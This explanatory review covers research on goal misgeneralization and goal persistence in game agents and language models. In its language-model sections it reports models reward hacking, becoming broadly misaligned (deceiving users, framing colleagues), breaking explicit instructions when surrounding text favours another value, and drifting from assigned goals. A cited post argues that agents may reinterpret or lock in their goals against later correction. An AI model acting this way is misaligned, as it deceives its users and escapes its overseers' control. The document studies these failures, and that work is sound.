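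A little variety in training also helps. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, agents were much better at pursuing a moved coin if 2 per cent of their training levels had a randomly placed one. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Shah and colleagues, reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect them anywhere. These levels separated the goal of reaching the coin from the goal of reaching the end of the level. Sometimes more variety is needed. In a maze game, agents trained with cheese in the top right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. When Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position in training within a region around the corner, the agents kept relying on the location until the region was quite large.

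In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and Nguyen (2024) found signs that the CoinRun agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all. They let agents ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. This improved performance, but agents that used their own internal state to decide when to ask did so only after they had already made mistakes. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so the agent never needed to represent it separately. If the agent doesn't represent the coin, it doesn't prefer the wall to the coin, and it has no desire for the coin that another goal could override.

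The agent doesn't have one consistent goal. Langosco and colleagues trained it as two connected parts, an "actor" that chooses movements and a "critic" that estimates value. They ran the critic on 950 images from different stages of levels. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no detectable difference to them. They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, where the coin had always been, so an agent acting on them would have stopped there. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right.

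The actor was therefore doing something the agent's own value function didn't support. This is override in one of the senses from the first section, in which the agent acts on something other than its estimate of reward, but "keep moving right" is hardly an abstract goal. It also happened only because training had stopped. This kind of algorithm uses the critic's estimates to train the actor, so with further training in those levels, the drop in value beyond the wall would have tended to discourage the actor from going through it.

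To say that any of these agents has a goal, researchers need a way to tell pursuit of the wrong goal from incompetence. Langosco and colleagues suggest comparing how probable an agent's path is if it was heading for a particular place with how probable the path is if the agent was only following fixed reactions to whatever was in front of it. They tried this on a small grid, with paths they generated themselves. The probability that a path came from a goal-seeking agent was 99.99 per cent for one leading straight to where the goal used to be, and 7 per cent for one that wandered at random from an unfamiliar starting point. They concede that the calculation soon becomes impractical in large and complex environments.

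### Keys without chests

In another of their games, which Matthew Barnett had suggested in 2019, the agent moves through a maze containing keys and chests. Opening a chest earns a reward and uses up a key. The possible failure is that an agent that has to do one thing (here, collect keys) in order to do another (open chests) comes to value both, and does only the first when it later becomes easy. A commenter on Hubinger's proposals thought this was the kind of failure researchers were most likely to produce with the agents they had.

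During training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key could open a chest. In the test, there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys it was already carrying, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

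The agent in the farm example ploughed forever because its reward function was faulty. In this experiment, the reward function was correct and rewarded the agent only for opening chests, but the agent still learned to value keys. Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys were an easier goal to learn because they appear more often than reward does.

This experiment comes closest of all of theirs to showing a subgoal overriding a reward, but the agent usually gives up very little. Its discount factor was 0.999, so spending 100 extra steps collecting useless keys before opening the last chest reduces the value of that chest's reward by less than a tenth, to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.905, of what it would have been immediately. The agent loses far more when it chases the keys on the display, since it never opens the remaining chests, but that looks more like confusion than pursuit of keys as a goal.

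Training had also ended before the test in all of these games, so the agents could not learn from the reward they were missing. The experiments therefore show that a learned goal can differ from the reward, but not that it can persist when the agent is trained on a reward that conflicts with it.

### Training the same agent twice

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) comes closer to testing whether a learned goal survives, because it gave agents a second round of training for a different goal. The agents were placed in small mazes, each with one object to find. The object was one of 12 combinations of colour (black, red or blue) and shape (cross, diamond, plus or ring). Reaching it gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode, and every other step gave a reward of −0.1.

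Brown and Young trained one agent for each of the 12 objects, for 3 million steps. They then copied each agent and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on one of the eight red or black objects, which gave 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two. They trained a further 190 agents in mazes that also contained a distractor, an object that gave no reward.

To find out what an agent had come to value, Brown and Young put it in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They used 24 objects, including some with a new colour, green, and two new shapes. Each agent played 100 episodes with each of the 276 possible pairs. Brown and Young summarised the results with Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. If one object scores 200 points more than another, the agent should reach it first in about 76 per cent of the episodes that pair them.

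Training did not require agents to choose consistently between unfamiliar objects, but they mostly did. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object an agent would favour in 90 per cent of the remaining pairs, excluding near ties. So it is reasonable to say that the agents had preferences, at least in the sense that a few numbers summarise their choices.

The agents' preferences depended on which features they were most sensitive to. Shape generally mattered more than colour. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, but one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Black, the colour of the maze walls, mattered least. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, colour mattered more than shape. An agent that had learned to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red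 line 89 per cent of the time. Which feature becomes the goal probably depends on details of the network and the pictures, so Shah's doubts about how useful it is to know this seem fair for any one game.

Agents kept preferences from their first goal after training on a second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still had strong preferences for blue things and for diamonds. This was true of two-stage agents in general, whether or not their two goals shared a feature. Features that appeared only in the first goal ended up with much higher scores than in otherwise similar agents that had never trained on them.

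When the two goals shared a feature, the value learned first also interfered with learning the new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red even more, and valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. The order of training mattered in these cases, but reversing it made no large difference when the goals had nothing in common.

### Why the old goals survived

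Brown and Young explain these results with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. If the agent gives an object a value v and there is nothing else to find, the probability that it reaches the object is

eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ)

Training on a goal raises the values of its features until the goal reaches a fixed target value. Suppose the target is 2, all values start at 0 and the agent learns every feature equally fast. The model then gives these values:

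| Training | Blue | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue diamond | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red diamond | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

In the second row, the blue diamond is still worth 2, because learning about red crosses doesn't change the values of blue or diamonds. In the last row, the agent starts its second stage with red already worth 1, so the value of a red cross has to rise by only 1 to reach the target, and red and cross share that increase.

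In the last row, a red diamond is worth 2.5 and a red cross 2, so the agent would prefer the diamond, its old goal, to the cross it has just been trained on. The order is the same with the numbers that Brown and Young fitted to their real agents, which let features differ in strength and affect one another. If training continues until the values settle, the red diamond ends up at 1.86 and the red cross at 1.43. With the same numbers, a blue diamond falls only from 1.43 to 1.17 during training on the red cross. These values are predictions from the model, not counts of what the agents did.

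The model predicts the agents' choices fairly well. It correctly predicted which object the agents favoured in 79 to 88 per cent of clear cases, depending on how one treats episodes in which the agent reached neither object. A version that used only the last stage of training was right in 72 to 77 per cent. A version that included both stages but not their order did almost as well as the full model, so what the agents had trained on generally mattered more than the order.

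But the second stage made it easy for the old goals to persist. Its mazes contained no blue diamonds, so the agent never learned that reaching one no longer earned a reward, and nothing extinguished the old values. Similarly, a person who moves to a country where nobody offers her cigarettes may keep her taste for them.

In Brown and Young's equations, training lowers the value of any distractor in the maze, and lowers it faster the more often the agent goes to it. This suggests that if the old goal, the blue diamond, had stayed in the second-stage mazes but no longer gave a reward, it would have lost value until the agent stopped visiting it. Some indirect evidence supports this part of the model, since a version fitted only to agents without distractors also made good predictions for agents with distractors. But the findings on persistence come only from agents trained without distractors.

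Brown and Young acknowledge other limits. They used one kind of network, one learning algorithm and one random starting point for each agent, and they trained no agent on more than two goals. "Red things" is also much less abstract than honesty or independence. The results are still useful to developers who train a system in several stages. A new stage that never revisits an old goal may leave it in place, and the system's good performance on the new task won't reveal that the goal remains.

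### Subgoals inside a sequence model

Brown and Young's agents had no separate level for choosing goals. As noted in the earlier discussion of hierarchy, a single network might contain extended actions without any visible boundary between its levels. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, found good evidence of this in small networks, and a way to train only at the higher level.

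The researchers used two simulated worlds. In one, an agent moves around a grid, and in the other, a four-legged robot called the "ant" controls each of its joints. In both, the task is to visit certain coloured places in the right order while avoiding walls and ignoring other colours. They recorded skilled agents doing this and trained a network to predict each next action from what had come before, much as a language model predicts the next word. The recordings contained no rewards and no labels for where an agent was heading.

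The network still learned to represent where the agents were heading. Using a simple statistical test, the researchers could identify the current subgoal, such as "go to blue", from the network's internal activations, and the test became more accurate as the network processed more of the agent's path. They could also control the subgoal by training a small linear adjustment to the activations for each colour and applying it halfway through the network. When they switched these adjustments on in the right order, the network completed tasks that were longer than those in its training and had the colours in new orders.

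This first version needed people to label the subgoals and choose when to change them. Kobayashi and colleagues then added a second network, the metacontroller, to do both. At each step, it proposes a new code for an adjustment and blends it with the previous one:

code = β × new code + (1 − β) × previous code

When β is close to 0, the agent continues what it was doing, and when β is close to 1, it switches. The metacontroller learned by predicting the recorded actions, and during this training it had access to the rest of each recording. Training included no labels marking where one subgoal ended and the next began, and no penalty for frequent switching. Even so, β came to stay near 0 for long stretches and to jump to nearly 1 when the recorded agent changed its destination.

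In the options framework, each code acts as a policy, and the jump in β is its stopping rule. Learned options tend to collapse, and these did too when the researchers trained the original network and the metacontroller together. For most settings, the metacontroller then switched only once, at the very start. The researchers avoided this by training the original network first and freezing it, which kept its representation of the subgoals intact.

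### Reinforcing subgoals instead of movements

The researchers next gave the agents harder tasks, with a single reward for visiting every place in the right order. They first tried GRPO, a common method for fine-tuning language models with rewards, which adjusts the probabilities of individual outputs. It failed because the agents succeeded too rarely for there to be much to reinforce. Before fine-tuning, random variation in the network's movements had roughly a one in a million chance of completing a task, so a million episodes would produce about one success on average, with about a 37 per cent chance of none.

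Their alternative, "internal RL", leaves the network and most of the metacontroller unchanged and trains only a new policy that chooses the codes. This policy can't look ahead. It picks a code, which the frozen network carries out until the next switch, when the policy picks again. If a task has four stops and six colours to choose from at each, random choices succeed on average once in 1,296 attempts, or about 770 times in a million. Each success also reinforces only four decisions instead of a hundred or more movements.

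Internal RL reached a high success rate in both worlds. GRPO and an older hierarchical method called CompILE did not succeed within a million episodes. A version of internal RL that had to choose a new code at every step started with a fairly high success rate but didn't improve, which suggests that the long actions matter for learning from a success as well as for reaching one by chance. Kobayashi and colleagues repeated each comparison 30 times. They caution that the tasks were artificial and built to have this structure, and that nobody yet knows whether the advantage would carry over to larger models.

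The experiments mostly show that "go to blue" is a skill rather than a goal. The network learned it by copying agents that were going to blue, and it goes to blue when the policy selects the right code. The policy selects that code because the whole sequence earned a reward. If the researchers rewarded visiting red first, the policy would probably learn to choose red first, and nothing in the results suggests that it would keep choosing blue first.

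The agent might still look committed to a subgoal, because the stopping rule stays frozen during internal RL and the policy can't abandon a subgoal halfway. If reaching blue became pointless while the ant was on its way there, the ant would probably keep walking, like the call-and-return agent that couldn't interrupt its fast. The skills would also survive any change of reward, but only because the researchers don't let the reward alter them.

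### Needs in order of priority

Instead of waiting to see which goals an agent learns, a designer can build in a ranking. Moyo (2024), in *Creating Hierarchical Dispositions of Needs in an Agent*, took the idea from Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of human needs, which runs from basic needs such as food up to self-actualisation. A second network watches the agent and produces three numbers, r₁, r₂ and r₃, one for each level of need. If R is the reward from the environment, the agent trains on

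r = R(r₁(r₂r₃ + r₂) + r₁) + R

which is the same as

r = R × (1 + r₁ × (1 + r₂ × (1 + r₃)))

When all three numbers are 1 and R is 1, the agent receives 4. If r₁ drops to 0, the two higher levels add nothing and it receives 1. If R drops to 0, it receives nothing, however well it is doing at every other level. The higher needs can therefore multiply the basic reward but can't replace it. An agent built this way could never increase its reward by giving up all its food for a cause, because the cause adds reward only while the agent has food.

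The formula works as intended only while the basic reward is positive, but Moyo tested it on a task where the reward is always zero or negative. The agent had to swing a pendulum upright and keep it there. When R is −2, an r₁ of 1 doubles the penalty, and an r₁ of −2 turns it into a reward of +2. The second network trains on the environment's reward alone, which somewhat discourages outputs that make the agent do worse at the task, but the formula doesn't guarantee the ranking.

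Moyo reports that agents with the extra levels learned faster and more steadily than agents without them. Adding the levels to an existing method also improved its average score from −155 to −125. However, the existing method's scores had a standard deviation of 32, and the comparison seems to rest on one run with the levels and one without. It is also unclear what the three levels stood for, because a pendulum has nothing like a need for safety or self-respect. Moyo didn't change the reward after training, so the experiment doesn't show whether a higher level would have kept any influence of its own.

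### The missing test

None of these experiments puts a learned high-level goal in conflict with a low-level reward that has changed. The key-collecting agents lost reward by pursuing a subgoal, but they had stopped learning. Brown and Young's agents kept learning, but their old goals did not reduce their reward. Kobayashi and colleagues' agent had a high level that chose subgoals, but it was trained only on a reward that favoured the right ones.

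The components for such a test exist. An experimenter could train the ant until its high level reliably chose blue, then stop rewarding blue and add a small penalty for each step towards it, while the high level kept learning. Blue would have to stay within reach so that the agent could learn that reaching it no longer earned a reward. The experimenter could then count the episodes before the agent stopped choosing blue, and see how that number changed as the penalty increased.

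She would need to compare the agent with one that has no high level but the same history and learning rate, because any learner takes time to change its behavior. The high level would also have to be free to interrupt a subgoal. If the agent with the high level still pursued blue for much longer than the other agent did, and its own value estimates already showed that blue was a loss, slow learning and patience would no longer work as the obvious explanations.

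## Experiments and observations on language models

Large language models learn concepts such as honesty and privacy from text before any training with rewards. Researchers can therefore use them to test much more abstract goals than they can with a simulated ant, which can learn to go to blue but has no such concepts. What counts as a low-level objective for a language model is less clear. It could be predicting the next token, earning the reward in a training task, or completing the subtask it was just given.

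### Tokens, rewards and subtasks

A language model first learns to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A commenter on *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* called this the most fundamental goal of such models. Whenever a model reads a token, it produces probabilities for the next one. The commenter thought a model could reason about this, and perhaps even come to prefer not to do it, but couldn't stop doing it.

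Producing tokens doesn't compete with honesty, because honest and flattering answers both consist of tokens. Predicting human text conflicts with honesty only where people would usually write something dishonest. Suppose someone asks for an opinion of a bad poem, and a model trained to predict human writing would praise it 80 per cent of the time. Later training might reduce that to 10 per cent, and nothing would push it back up, because the developer has stopped training the model to predict text. Some habits from prediction training can still persist, such as continuing a pattern already in the text.

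Later training uses rewards. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes rewards based on people's judgements, another AI system's judgements, and automatic checks like those used in mathematics and coding. These rewards are the closest equivalent to a game agent's reward, and they usually stop once the model is in use.

An agent built from a language model receives subtasks, such as "make this test pass". It carries them out because its training rewarded following instructions, so the subtasks don't need rewards of their own. If the agent refuses a subtask to protect somebody's privacy, one tendency from training has overridden another, and the agent isn't giving up any reward at that moment.

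### Delegation by text

An agent with a large task may write a plan and assign parts of it to other agents, often copies of the same model. In feudal reinforcement learning, a manager rewards its worker for obeying, but here the manager only sends a message. The worker has to reconstruct the goal from that message using its own concepts.

Suppose a woman asks a planning agent for a cheap hotel in Lisbon near the hospital where her father is having an operation. The planner tells a worker agent to "find a cheap hotel in Lisbon", and the worker finds one 12 kilometres from the hospital. The worker completed its subtask perfectly, but the planner had left out a condition. Including the reason for the trip would help the worker deal with things nobody thought to specify, such as how late she can check in. It would also make the message longer, and planners delegate partly to avoid passing on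 every detail.

Omitting one instruction can make a capable model less consistent in following its goal. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had models manage a simulated investment fund. In one comparison, two sets of instructions differed only in whether they said explicitly that the agent had to use its entire budget, including money already in stocks. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini followed its goal consistently with that sentence and struggled without it. The sentence made little difference to most of the other models.

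When one agent passes a goal to another, the message can also leave out that the goal is only a means to something else. Suppose a planner is told to maximise profit for a year so that the company can afford to cut its emissions. If it tells a worker to "maximise profit", the worker has no way of knowing that it should ever stop, and profit becomes an end in itself although neither agent's values have changed.

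### The same reward under a different description

Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. For example, a model asked to write a program might find a way to pass the tests without solving the problem. Models that learn to do this sometimes start to misbehave in unrelated situations too, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic changed how the training instructions described reward hacking. According to the summary in Jose and Stastny's *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), models told that hacking was acceptable still learned to hack, but their misbehaviour didn't spread beyond hacking.

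Jose and Stastny repeated the comparison with a smaller, open set-up. They trained Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so that an honest solution would fail. In one version, they also told the model that passing the tests was its only goal and that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case. The tests and the reward were the same in both versions. They scored misalignment from 0 to 1 by averaging ten measures, which included deceiving users, cooperating with harmful requests and framing a colleague for misconduct.

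The researchers also tried to change the model's beliefs before the reward training by training a copy of it on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses.

| How the model learned about reward hacking | Misalignment after it learned to hack |
|---|---|
| Nothing described it as acceptable | 0.25 to 0.36 |
| The training instructions described it as acceptable | Close to that of models that never hacked |
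| Earlier documents described it as acceptable | 0.37 to 0.55 |

The ranges cover individual training runs, five for the first row and four for the last. Even the least misaligned model trained on the documents scored worse than every model given no excuse for hacking.

The example of the diamond in the vault may help explain why the instructions work. "Cheat whenever it pays" and "do what the instructions allow" would earn the same reward throughout this training, so the reward can't determine which one a model learns. Calling the hack acceptable makes the model more likely to learn the second. The instructions therefore affect what the learned goal refers to, but they don't help the model resist the reward, since it still hacks.

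#### Why the description might matter

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found a similar effect in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example answers instead of earning rewards. They changed the requests but not the answers. For instance, when the example programs worked only on the visible test, the training request asked for such programs. When later given ordinary requests, the model wrote more correct programs and fewer hacks than one trained on the same answers with ordinary requests.

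The technique also worked on restaurant reviews. In the training examples, every review that mentioned the ambience had a high score, and no other review did. Models learned to rely on this pattern and did badly when the researchers reversed it. They relied on it less afterwards if the training requests included an instruction to give higher scores to reviews that mentioned ambience. The best wording of this instruction recovered most of the lost accuracy. Instructions about food or shoe size were much less effective, so the benefit didn't come merely from having different instructions in training.

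Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, suggest that the request reduces how much the model has to change. Suppose a model hacks 5 per cent of the time after an ordinary request and 80 per cent of the time when asked to hack. In the simplest kind of training, each example of hacking changes the model in proportion to how far that rate falls short of 100 per cent, which is 95 points with the ordinary request but only 20 with the request to hack. The smaller shortfall is much like the small prediction error that protected a self-rewarding concept from extinction. Wichers and colleagues' results mostly fit this explanation. Requests that elicited the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training generally worked better, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in four of the five cases tested.

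A less encouraging possibility is that the model still learns the behaviour but ties it to the wording of the training request. Riché and Warncke (2026) raised this concern in *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* and re-examined seven of the earlier set-ups. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) also supports this possibility, finding that a prompt was more likely to bring back the suppressed behaviour if it put the model into an internal state similar to its state during training. The evidence is correlational and covers two behaviours in one family of models, but it suggests that the model retains the behaviour.

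The size of the benefit varies. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that a strong training request reduced emergent misalignment from about 7 per cent to 0.2 or 0.3 per cent in three small models. But Wichers and colleagues found that changing "behave as if" to "respond as if" in one request made that request much less effective. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog reports that longer training sometimes weakened the effect.

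The clearest failure to reproduce the benefit with rewards comes from the UK AI Security Institute. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tried six wordings on a small open model and saw no clear improvement. They ran each wording only once, and their models were not very misaligned to begin with. When a reader pointed out the low rates and wide error bars, Golechha and colleagues agreed that these made it hard to conclude much. Their result is weak evidence against the effect, and Jose and Stastny's five runs deserve more weight.

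#### When a belief does not control what follows

Rewards for hacking made the model in Jose and Stastny's experiment more misaligned, even though the documents it had read appeared to work at first. It described reward hacking favourably, kept to that view in debates, and approved of its own hacks more than the original model did.

Jose and Stastny think that ordinary text had already taught the model to associate reward hacking with bad behaviour, and that the documents were too weak to break this association. But documents could create a new association. When the researchers wrote 19,000 documents linking reward hacking with a preference for judging actions by their consequences, a model that later learned to hack started to reason that way more often.

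The documents also made the model behave worse on one of the ten measures before the reward training began, but the final differences remained when the researchers excluded that measure. The researchers tested only one model and one set of tasks, and an AI company could use far more text. Still, the experiment shows that a model can consistently endorse an idea without that idea controlling what it learns from later rewards.

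### Goals under pressure in long runs

Other experiments test how long a model keeps to a goal stated in its instructions, without changing its training. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They instructed the model either to maximise profit or to minimise the emissions of the companies it invested in. They then gave it emails and news articles that favoured the other goal without directly ordering it to change.

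The drift score is how far the share of the budget invested according to the goal falls below the share in a run without pressure. If the share is 60 per cent instead of 80, the score is 0.2. After 30 rounds of trading, the four models' scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Telling the models that the assigned goal was their only one, and to ignore the other, nearly eliminated the drift.

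Changing goals at the right time was harder. In another version, a model had to pursue profit temporarily, then return to reducing emissions once the fund had grown large enough. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch back in 240 runs, even when the temporary phase had lasted 64 rounds and filled more than 90,000 tokens, but it sometimes failed to sell enough of the stocks it already held. All the models were more prone to this failure than to buying new stocks that went against the goal.

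This resembles the agent that collected useless keys, but no reward during the run had taught these models to value profit. Arike and colleagues suspected that the models were copying their own earlier behaviour. When the researchers replaced the temporary phase with one long, meaningless message, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instructions wasn't the main cause. Filling the history with examples of the model replying in nonsense increased the drift. Many of the correlations behind the copying explanation weren't statistically significant, but it is plausible because next-token prediction trains a model to continue patterns. If it is right, a low-level habit was overriding the assigned goal.

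#### Inheriting another agent's drift

Menon and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. With clear instructions to maximise profit, they all kept to the goal for 30 rounds, apart from minor fluctuations. The researchers then had each model take over from GPT-4o mini, which had drifted from the goal during its own 30 rounds. The new model was given the whole history and had 10 more rounds to correct the drift.

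Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the goal consistently. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued the drift. Versions of Gemini and Claude that wrote out their reasoning usually identified the right goal but struggled to carry it out. The message about the hotel failed because it passed on too little, but a handover can also fail by passing on too much. All of these handovers used a single transcript from GPT-4o mini, and companies have since released more capable models.

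In a hospital version of the experiment, models had instructions to treat insured patients before uninsured ones, while deaths and messages from the administration put pressure on them to treat the sickest first. Most models recovered after a handover, and most of the newer ones followed the insurance rule for 45 rounds. Many people would prefer that they had broken this rule, so low drift doesn't by itself mean that a model is behaving well.

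A model can also persist with a goal because it fails to detect that the goal has changed. Menon and colleagues let models pursue profit for 15 rounds, then edited the original instructions to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit, while the version of Claude that reasoned before acting usually switched. An observer who saw only that the standard version kept pursuing profit might have concluded that it valued profit more.

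#### When a trained value opposes the instruction

Pressure affects a model differently when it appeals to something the model already values. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 tasks in a row and an instruction that favoured one value over another. For example, the instruction might require an agent to keep users' data complete and identifiable, or to anonymise it. In some runs, the codebase contained arguments for the opposite choice. The researchers ran each combination ten times with each of three models.

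GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 often broke the instruction to keep data identifiable when the text contained arguments for privacy, but they almost never broke the instruction to anonymise it when the text contained arguments for usefulness. In a comparison between efficiency and security, GPT-5 mini at first followed the instruction to favour efficiency, but by the ninth task it was breaking it in every run. Grok Code Fast 1's clearest deliberate violations, by contrast, went against privacy.

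Of the experiments on language models, these come closest to showing an abstract value overriding an immediate subtask. The agents had learned in training to protect privacy, and they did so despite an explicit instruction. But the value usually needed support from the surrounding text, and following the instruction wouldn't have earned the agents any reward. A developer might welcome the protection of privacy but not want an agent's obedience to depend on what it reads.

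### Trained character and stated values

Companies deliberately train some of these values into their models through character training, which shapes the personality and values of the assistant that users talk to. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published an open method for this in *Open Character Training*. It uses written descriptions of a character and synthetic text in which the model reflects on itself. They trained three models to adopt 11 characters, ranging from humorous and caring to malevolent. They report that this shaped the models more effectively than instructions alone or direct adjustments to the models' internal activity.

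Maiya and colleagues checked the result using the models' choices as well as their style, because a model can describe a value without acting on it. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) uses two terms from economics for this difference. A stated preference is the principle a model gives when asked a general question, and a revealed preference is the pattern in its choices in concrete situations.

How well a model's stated values predict its choices depends partly on how researchers ask. Most tests force a model to choose one of two options. *Mind the Gap* (2026) found that stated values predicted forced choices much better if models could say, when asked about their values, that they had no clear preference. When neutral answers were allowed in the concrete situations, many models kept answering that it depended or that the options were equal, and the correlation fell to around zero or below. A model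 that seems inconsistent may therefore have only a weak preference, which a forced choice makes look stronger than it is.

*Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) gave models everyday dilemmas, then repeated them with the values on each side spelled out. Larger models, and models with more training in how to behave, generally changed their choices less. This makes it less likely that these models act against their values simply because they fail to recognise which values are involved.

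Choosing in an imaginary dilemma is still close to stating a preference. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), 20 models from ten companies had to carry out the tasks they chose. Their preferences were similar, and among questions they favoured those that involved explaining concepts and solving technical problems. The paper also cites Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), who found a substantial gap between the values that models stated and the actions they took. But a model doesn't obviously sacrifice anything by performing one task instead of another, so these choices show what it tends towards but not how much it would give up.

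Arike and colleagues found that models' descriptions of their goals matched their behaviour fairly well. GPT-4o mini, which drifted most, usually stated a goal other than the original one, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. This doesn't contradict Jose and Stastny's finding. A model at the end of a trading run can see what it has just done, so it may describe its current behaviour accurately, which is easier than predicting how another round of training will change it.

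Later training can also undo a trained character. Jose and Stastny cite a 2026 study by Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI, in which the benefits of training on documents about good behaviour often disappeared after further training. However, Greenblatt and colleagues reported in December 2024 that a model's earlier values can sometimes resist retraining.

### Models that reason about their own goals

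The experiments on drift test whether a model keeps to its goal. *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default*, a post from September 2025, examines what happens if a model starts to reason about what its goal is. Its example is a hypothetical successor to Claude that is helpful and ethical, works on long projects, and has some lasting memory.

Such an agent has to move up and down a hierarchy of goals. When it finishes sorting some product reviews, it traces that task back to its purpose, comparing products, and then to the user's request for the comparison. The same process could lead it to examine why it follows users' requests. It would then have no further instruction to consult, because its most basic goals exist only as tendencies that training left in the network.

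The post accepts the obvious objection that an agent gains nothing by changing its goal, since an agent that wants to fetch coffee won't fetch it if it decides to do something else. But the post argues that the agent does gain by understanding a vague goal better, and that it may reinterpret the goal in the process. The agent might conclude that it should follow instructions or do what its developers meant. It might also decide that "helpfulness" means following any suggestion in its recent text, whether or not a person made it, or that preventing harm requires forcing people to be safe.

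This is related to value systematisation, but the change comes from deliberate reasoning rather than training. The reasoning could also take the agent far from the situations it was tested in. A person may consider what would happen if they gave money to everyone who asked. An AI system might consider how its values would apply if it ran the world, and adopt an answer that never came up in training and so was never corrected.

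Training could discourage this, but according to the post, the effect would probably be weak. An agent that abandons its task halfway loses reward, so it learns not to. As it abandons tasks less often, it has fewer failures to learn from. Training may therefore stop strengthening the effect once it is just strong enough for the training tasks. Training also rewards careful reasoning about subgoals and about what users mean, which is hard to separate from reasoning about goals in general. Developers could monitor the agent's written reasoning, but they would probably miss some cases, according to the post, and an agent with memory might need to reach a bad conclusion only once.

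An agent with several open-ended goals has to decide which matter most. It might then try to make that ranking permanent, since it has a reason to stop its future self from changing it. Fixing the ranking would be useful if the agent had understood its goals correctly, but dangerous otherwise.

The post's author knew of no experiment that tested this directly. The closest was a 2024 study by Lucassen and colleagues, which examined whether earlier models moved sensibly between goals and subgoals. In a single conversation, Claude Opus 4.1 could follow most of the argument but needed a lot of prompting. It also suggested, partly unprompted, guarding against later changes in how it interpreted its goals.

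The commenter who compared goals to thirst objected that reasoning about a goal is different from changing it. Following instructions isn't as mechanically fixed as producing tokens, but developers have used an enormous amount of computation to train models to do it. The commenter thought this training might shape a model more thoroughly than anything shapes a particular thought in a human brain. They expected other problems, such as a model learning a slightly wrong version of following instructions, but found it very hard to imagine a model abandoning the goal altogether by reasoning about it.

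The objection is strongest against the claim that a model would suddenly reject its instructions, but the post's argument doesn't depend on that claim. A model that has learned a slightly wrong version of instruction-following could do something its developers never intended while still following instructions as it understands them. Saebo and colleagues' agents also show that other trained values can override instructions without any reflection on ultimate goals. Menon and colleagues' results are somewhat reassuring because models that reasoned before acting often followed their instructions better. But those models were reasoning about investments for a few dozen rounds, and nothing prompted them to consider why they should obey.

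Another commenter doubted that moderate progress would bring a sudden transition. They expected typical behaviour to improve while rare failures became more serious. The author agreed that a system like the imagined one would at first look much like today's, and said the "phase shift" in the post meant an agent settling on fixed goals, not a jump in ability.

Another commenter asked whether an agent would have to set its priorities deliberately, or whether it might come across an idea in a long conversation, feel that it had wanted this all along, and pursue it from then on. They suggested giving a model slightly contradictory goals over a very long run to see whether and how it settled on one. They thought the answer for more powerful systems would depend heavily on how their memory worked, because memory determines how much a system can change after its developers release it.
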